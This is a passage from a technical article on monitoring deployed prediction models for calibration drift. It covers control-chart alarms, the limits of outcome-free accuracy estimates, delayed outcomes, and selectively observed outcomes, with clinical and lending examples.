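On data from January 2016 to August 2025, Xu's alarm for the level first sounded in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The main alarm for the slope never sounded, even though the scores were overconfident from the beginning. The slope was already 0.76 in the reference period, when it should have been 1, but the alarm only tests whether the slope has fallen below 0.646.

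A second rule looks for any change in slope. It signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019, although the retrained model's average slope estimate was lower after that date than before. The rule guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, which is a weak guarantee for a monitor meant to run for years. In simulations with a constant slope, however, it raised false alarms in only about 2 to 4% of 116-month runs.

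### Without outcomes, calibration cannot be established

All these monitors require outcomes. Even NIS, which doesn't need the true state, compares a forecast with the next sensor reading. Suppose a two-class diagnostic model runs in two clinics whose patients have the same distribution of inputs. Its confidence is 0.9 for every patient, but in clinic B a new variant of the disease has changed how symptoms relate to the true diagnosis.

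| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Coverage of 90% prediction sets | 90% | 75% |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.655 |
| Log loss minus entropy | 0 | +0.330 |

As with any concept shift, statistics calculated from inputs and predictions alone are the same in both clinics, so they cannot reveal the overconfidence in clinic B. A change in entropy can still prompt an operator to collect outcomes, but entropy may not change when it should, as happened when digit classifiers were given letters.

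### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods nevertheless estimate accuracy without outcomes from the new context. Each replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

| Method | Estimate | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The mean probability of the predicted class | The model is calibrated on average in the new context |
| Difference of confidences | Known accuracy minus the fall in average confidence | The signed calibration error has not changed |
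| Thresholded confidence | The share of cases above a threshold that matched accuracy on labelled data | The same threshold still matches accuracy |
| Importance weighting | Accuracy on old labelled cases, reweighted to resemble the new inputs | The relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and the old data include similar inputs |

All four would estimate the same accuracy for clinic B as for clinic A. Using average confidence to check for overconfidence is also circular. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that average confidence matches accuracy if the model is well calibrated, which is what the check is supposed to test. For the satellite-image classifiers under the heaviest simulated cloud, average confidence would have misestimated accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

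The other methods can do better under some shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared performance estimates for heart images under simulated shifts. The average error was 15.1 points with raw confidence, 9.8 after temperature scaling, 14.4 with the difference of confidences and 3.2 with thresholded confidence. But thresholding a different score, calculated from the network's raw outputs, gave an error of 18.8 points. Without outcomes, an operator can't directly check which version works in the new context.

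*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) says many such methods are weak because they rely on the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under shift. It adds evidence from a second, more general model. This can help if the two models make different mistakes, but it relies on the untested assumption that the second model is accurate in the new context. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where the change originates.

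### Outcomes that arrive late

Outcomes often arrive only after weeks or months. If the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, it only makes the chart out of date. An operator who learns every outcome after 30 days will get the alarm 30 days later than one who learns it immediately.

The chart is biased if one outcome becomes known sooner than the other. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 new borrowers a 10% probability of defaulting within a year. A default is known when it happens, but a loan counts as sound only after the full year. If 50 borrowers default in the first six months, the known outcomes are 50 defaults and no sound loans, even though the forecasts may be perfectly calibrated. The operator can avoid this bias by adding each loan to the chart only when its year is over, but the alarm will then be slower.

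Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, fill the gap in another way, by counting each case according to the model's own class probabilities until its outcome arrives. A pending case with a predicted event probability of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of an event and 0.1 of a non-event. They note that any calibration error in these probabilities biases the interim estimate. In their tests on real data, the correction recovered recall in some settings but only partly recovered other measures, such as precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

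This substitution cannot be used to test calibration. If outcomes follow the model's probabilities, the expected log loss equals the entropy, so every pending case contributes zero to log loss minus entropy. If half the outcomes in clinic B were pending, the difference would be +0.165 instead of +0.330. The newest cases, where a new shift would appear first, would look perfectly calibrated.

### Outcomes for selected cases only

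Some outcomes are never observed. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital confirms certain diagnoses only in patients its doctors choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly these missing outcomes can mislead when doctors use information that the model lacks.

Suppose a heart condition leaves no trace in an electrocardiogram (ECG) and affects 5% of patients whatever their ECG looks like. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90% of those who have the condition, because of symptoms or blood results, and 5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, 49% of the tested patients with a normal ECG have the condition, compared with 0.6% of the untested ones. If doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG regardless of symptoms, 5% of those tested have the condition. A model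 trained on tested patients would therefore predict a high risk for patients with a normal ECG. It would be well calibrated among tested patients, so a control chart that receives only their outcomes would give no warning.

Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, to predict who would then need a procedure to restore blood flow. The models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, so untested patients with higher scores tended to have fewer cardiac events.

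The untested patients had no catheter result, so the team used major cardiac events within 30 days as their outcome instead. This difference in outcomes alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, since models trained on forms of heart attack visible in an ECG still reached AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. AUROC measures ranking, so it does not show how large the calibration error was.

If the recorded data contain everything that influenced the selection, an evaluator can correct for it by giving more weight to known outcomes from the kinds of cases that are rarely tested. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls this condition selection on observables. The condition fails in the ECG example because the doctors had other information that is missing from the model's data.

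Without such an assumption, the known outcomes only give a range of possible values. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of risks compatible with the observed outcomes, and the same reasoning applies to coverage. If 60 of 100 outcomes are known and 54 of them lie inside their intervals, coverage over all 100 cases could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

An operator can narrow this range by collecting outcomes for a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unchecked, which requires no assumption about why the others were selected. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% takes about 250 independent outcomes, so an operator who checks a random 5% of these cases would need about 5,000 of them.
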